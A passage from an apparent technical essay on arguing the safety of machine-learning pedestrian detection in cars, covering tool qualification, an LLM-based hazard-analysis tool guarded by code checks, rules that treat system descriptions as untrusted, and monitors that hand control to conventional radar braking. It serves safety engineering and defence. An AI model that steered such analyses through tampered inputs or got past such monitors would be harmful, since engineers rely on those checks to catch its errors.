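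The rating applies to a particular use of the tool, so one analyser can receive two ratings. When it suggests weaknesses for the second claim, engineers check every suggestion on new images and would catch a false one, which supports level 1. When the makers cite its failure to find weaknesses as evidence for the third claim, no later step is certain to catch a miss, so the same software could receive level 3. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) similarly argues that other means rarely detect the errors that tools for testing machine learning should find. Several of these tools could therefore need qualification, which would be troublesome because they are complex.

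One way to qualify a tool is to validate it on test cases. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes doing this for an existing verification tool. The engineers considered a subset of all possible cases sufficient because they wanted to establish the tool's accuracy, not cover every case. This is reasonable for software that applies fixed rules, but a learned analyser that passes every test case may still fail on the next one for reasons nobody can trace. Its makers should therefore report a detection rate with an interval instead of a simple pass, and they can measure that rate using planted weaknesses.

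Experience from use is another accepted argument, but a long record without complaints is weak evidence that an analyser misses few weaknesses. The 2019 paper gives the example of a framework for managing machine learning that runs on thousands of computers. If such software crashed or corrupted files, somebody would have complained. But users can't complain about a weakness an analyser missed if they never learn of it.

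The newer documents hardly fill this gap. ISO's specification on AI in road vehicles has no specific guidelines for such tools. Burton and Herd's argument includes a claim about development tools, but it concerns tools whose errors cause insufficiencies during training and deployment, whereas an analyser that overlooks the dusk problem leaves an existing insufficiency in place.

### Hazard analysis of the tool itself

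Tetteh and colleagues apply hazard analysis to the analysing tool itself, an approach they call meta-STPA. Their tool combines a language model with ordinary program code that checks the model's output and blocks reports with unresolved errors. They treat the language model, the checks, the comparison between models, the block on reports and the engineer on call as controllers, and work through how each one's actions could be unsafe.

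Tetteh and colleagues found hazards that an analysis of a brake or a pump would not normally include. The tool might fail to log a request to the model, or attribute two parts of one analysis to different model versions. Someone might override the block and send out a faulty report, or tamper with the description of the system to steer the analysis. They turned the results into 29 rules. Eight govern how the tool operates, such as recording the model version and treating every system description as untrusted. The other 21 govern what it writes. For example, it must not invent safety standards and must state what the analysis may have missed.

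Tetteh and colleagues tested the rules with 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes. The 21 rules about content raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding the eight operating rules made no measurable difference, which they expected because single requests don't test logging or version control.

Tetteh and colleagues also had language models analyse a description of the tool, to see whether the analysis would produce the same principles. Text from two stronger models working together matched all eight operating rules and 18 of the 21 others, while text from a weaker pair matched three and 12. But a program counted the matches by looking for key phrases, and the weaker pair matched more of the operating rules with no written rules in its instructions (six) than with all of them (three). They report this, along with an earlier, more favourable result that they couldn't reproduce.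 They conclude that the score can be used to distinguish an AI tool from a piece of hardware but doesn't measure how strong the rules are. No safety engineers have yet scored the analyses independently.

The precautions are sensible and take little effort. If the makers of the invented car discover that one version of a model gives poor results, they can use a log to find which entries in the hazard analysis came from it. The method offers less support for the third claim, because only one of the eight operating rules, the one on comparing several models, bears directly on missed hazards. A model that examines its own tool is also limited by its own blind spots, so this is the least independent check. The makers would still need planted hazards or an outside expert to estimate how much the tool misses.

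### Letting the rest of the car carry the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby would put much less weight on any claim about what is inside the detector. They argue that testing is not enough for critical systems, because engineers also need to know how a system works and why it has the properties safety requires. Nobody knows this about a neural network, so they would treat it as an untrusted black box and have something else check or guard it during operation. In the invented car, the fifth claim would then matter most.

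Winther and Fredriksen set out what such an argument has to establish when a new AI controller takes over from conventional control logic that engineers already trust. Adapted to the invented car, with simple radar-based braking as the conventional part, the claims would be:

1. A monitor notices that the car is leaving safe limits and hands control to the conventional logic in time.
2. The conventional logic can then prevent the collision.
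3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the conventional logic from doing its job.

This approach has an advantage over a list of weaknesses because the guard can catch errors nobody has foreseen. The makers would also have less to prove after each retraining. Winther and Fredriksen argue that the AI could even keep learning in operation, since the safety argument does not depend on how the AI works.

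The guard still has to work in the situations where the detector fails. Suppose the radar brakes in 95 per cent of all encounters. If its failures were independent of the camera's, adding it would reduce the car's failures from 2.2 to 0.11 per 1,000. But in the worked argument, it braked in only three quarters of the encounters where the camera failed, perhaps because a parked van hid the person from both sensors. The actual rate was 0.54 per 1,000, five times what the makers would have calculated by assuming independence. To discover this, they had to test the radar on the camera's failures, and they could start from a list of the camera's weak slices.

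A more basic objection is that perception often has no conventional substitute. According to the US National Academies (2025), in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, machine learning is by far the most successful way to build perception systems that detect and locate people, animals and obstacles. The alternatives can be expensive or crude. Winther and Fredriksen suggest keeping a car in its lane without AI by fitting it with sensors that detect a cable in the road, but this works only on roads that have one. They also suggest using radar with simple rules to avoid collisions, but SMIRK needed its neural network to decide which of the objects on the radar were pedestrians. Without that step, a car would have to brake for every object or risk ignoring a person.

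Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this objection. They write that a guard for perception may itself need AI, and they call for research on AI-based checkers that work differently from the software they check and demonstrably fail less often. To show that a checker fails less often, engineers would have to search it for weaknesses and defend the third claim, that the search was adequate, for the checker too.

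Their advice is still sound where a conventional guard exists. It suits a motorway better than a crowded street. On a motorway, a car can reasonably brake for any large obstacle in its lane, but on a crowded street it has to distinguish a person about to cross from a dozen standing on the pavement. The makers of the hypothetical car would do well to let the radar handle every encounter it can, so that they can spend their effort finding weaknesses that the camera and radar share.

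### Ten gaps in the research

The National Academies' report names ten gaps in research on machine learning for safety-critical systems. Arranged by the claims they would help to support, the gaps are:

| Part of the argument | What researchers still need |
|---|---|
| Requirements and known weaknesses | Tools for specifying and collecting the right data; benchmark datasets for safety-critical tasks; ways to detect when a network has learned a relationship that isn't causal; explanations of predictions that work at scale |
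| Adequacy of the search | Verification methods for large networks; ways to evaluate whole applications throughout their life; metrics for particular scenarios and tasks |
| Reduced weaknesses | Learning algorithms that cope with a changing mix of scenarios; ways to prevent non-causal learning |
| Errors caught in operation | Ways to express uncertainty about complex predictions; ways to calibrate that uncertainty; guardrails for particular scenarios |

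The report says verification methods are orders of magnitude behind the perception models in current use, because researchers mostly test them on small networks and small images. It also finds that most evaluation covers only the model, and that methods for evaluating a complete system in its real surroundings hardly exist.

Better benchmarks would probably strengthen the third claim soonest. The National Academies want datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be. If these datasets also contained deliberately planted weaknesses, developers could compare analysers on the same test, and carmakers would not have to invent one for each tool.

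None of the ten gaps covers how to qualify a learned tool that analyses another learned component. The report comes closest when it leaves open whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of object are missing from a training set. The makers of the invented car have the same problem when they try to estimate how many weaknesses their search has missed.
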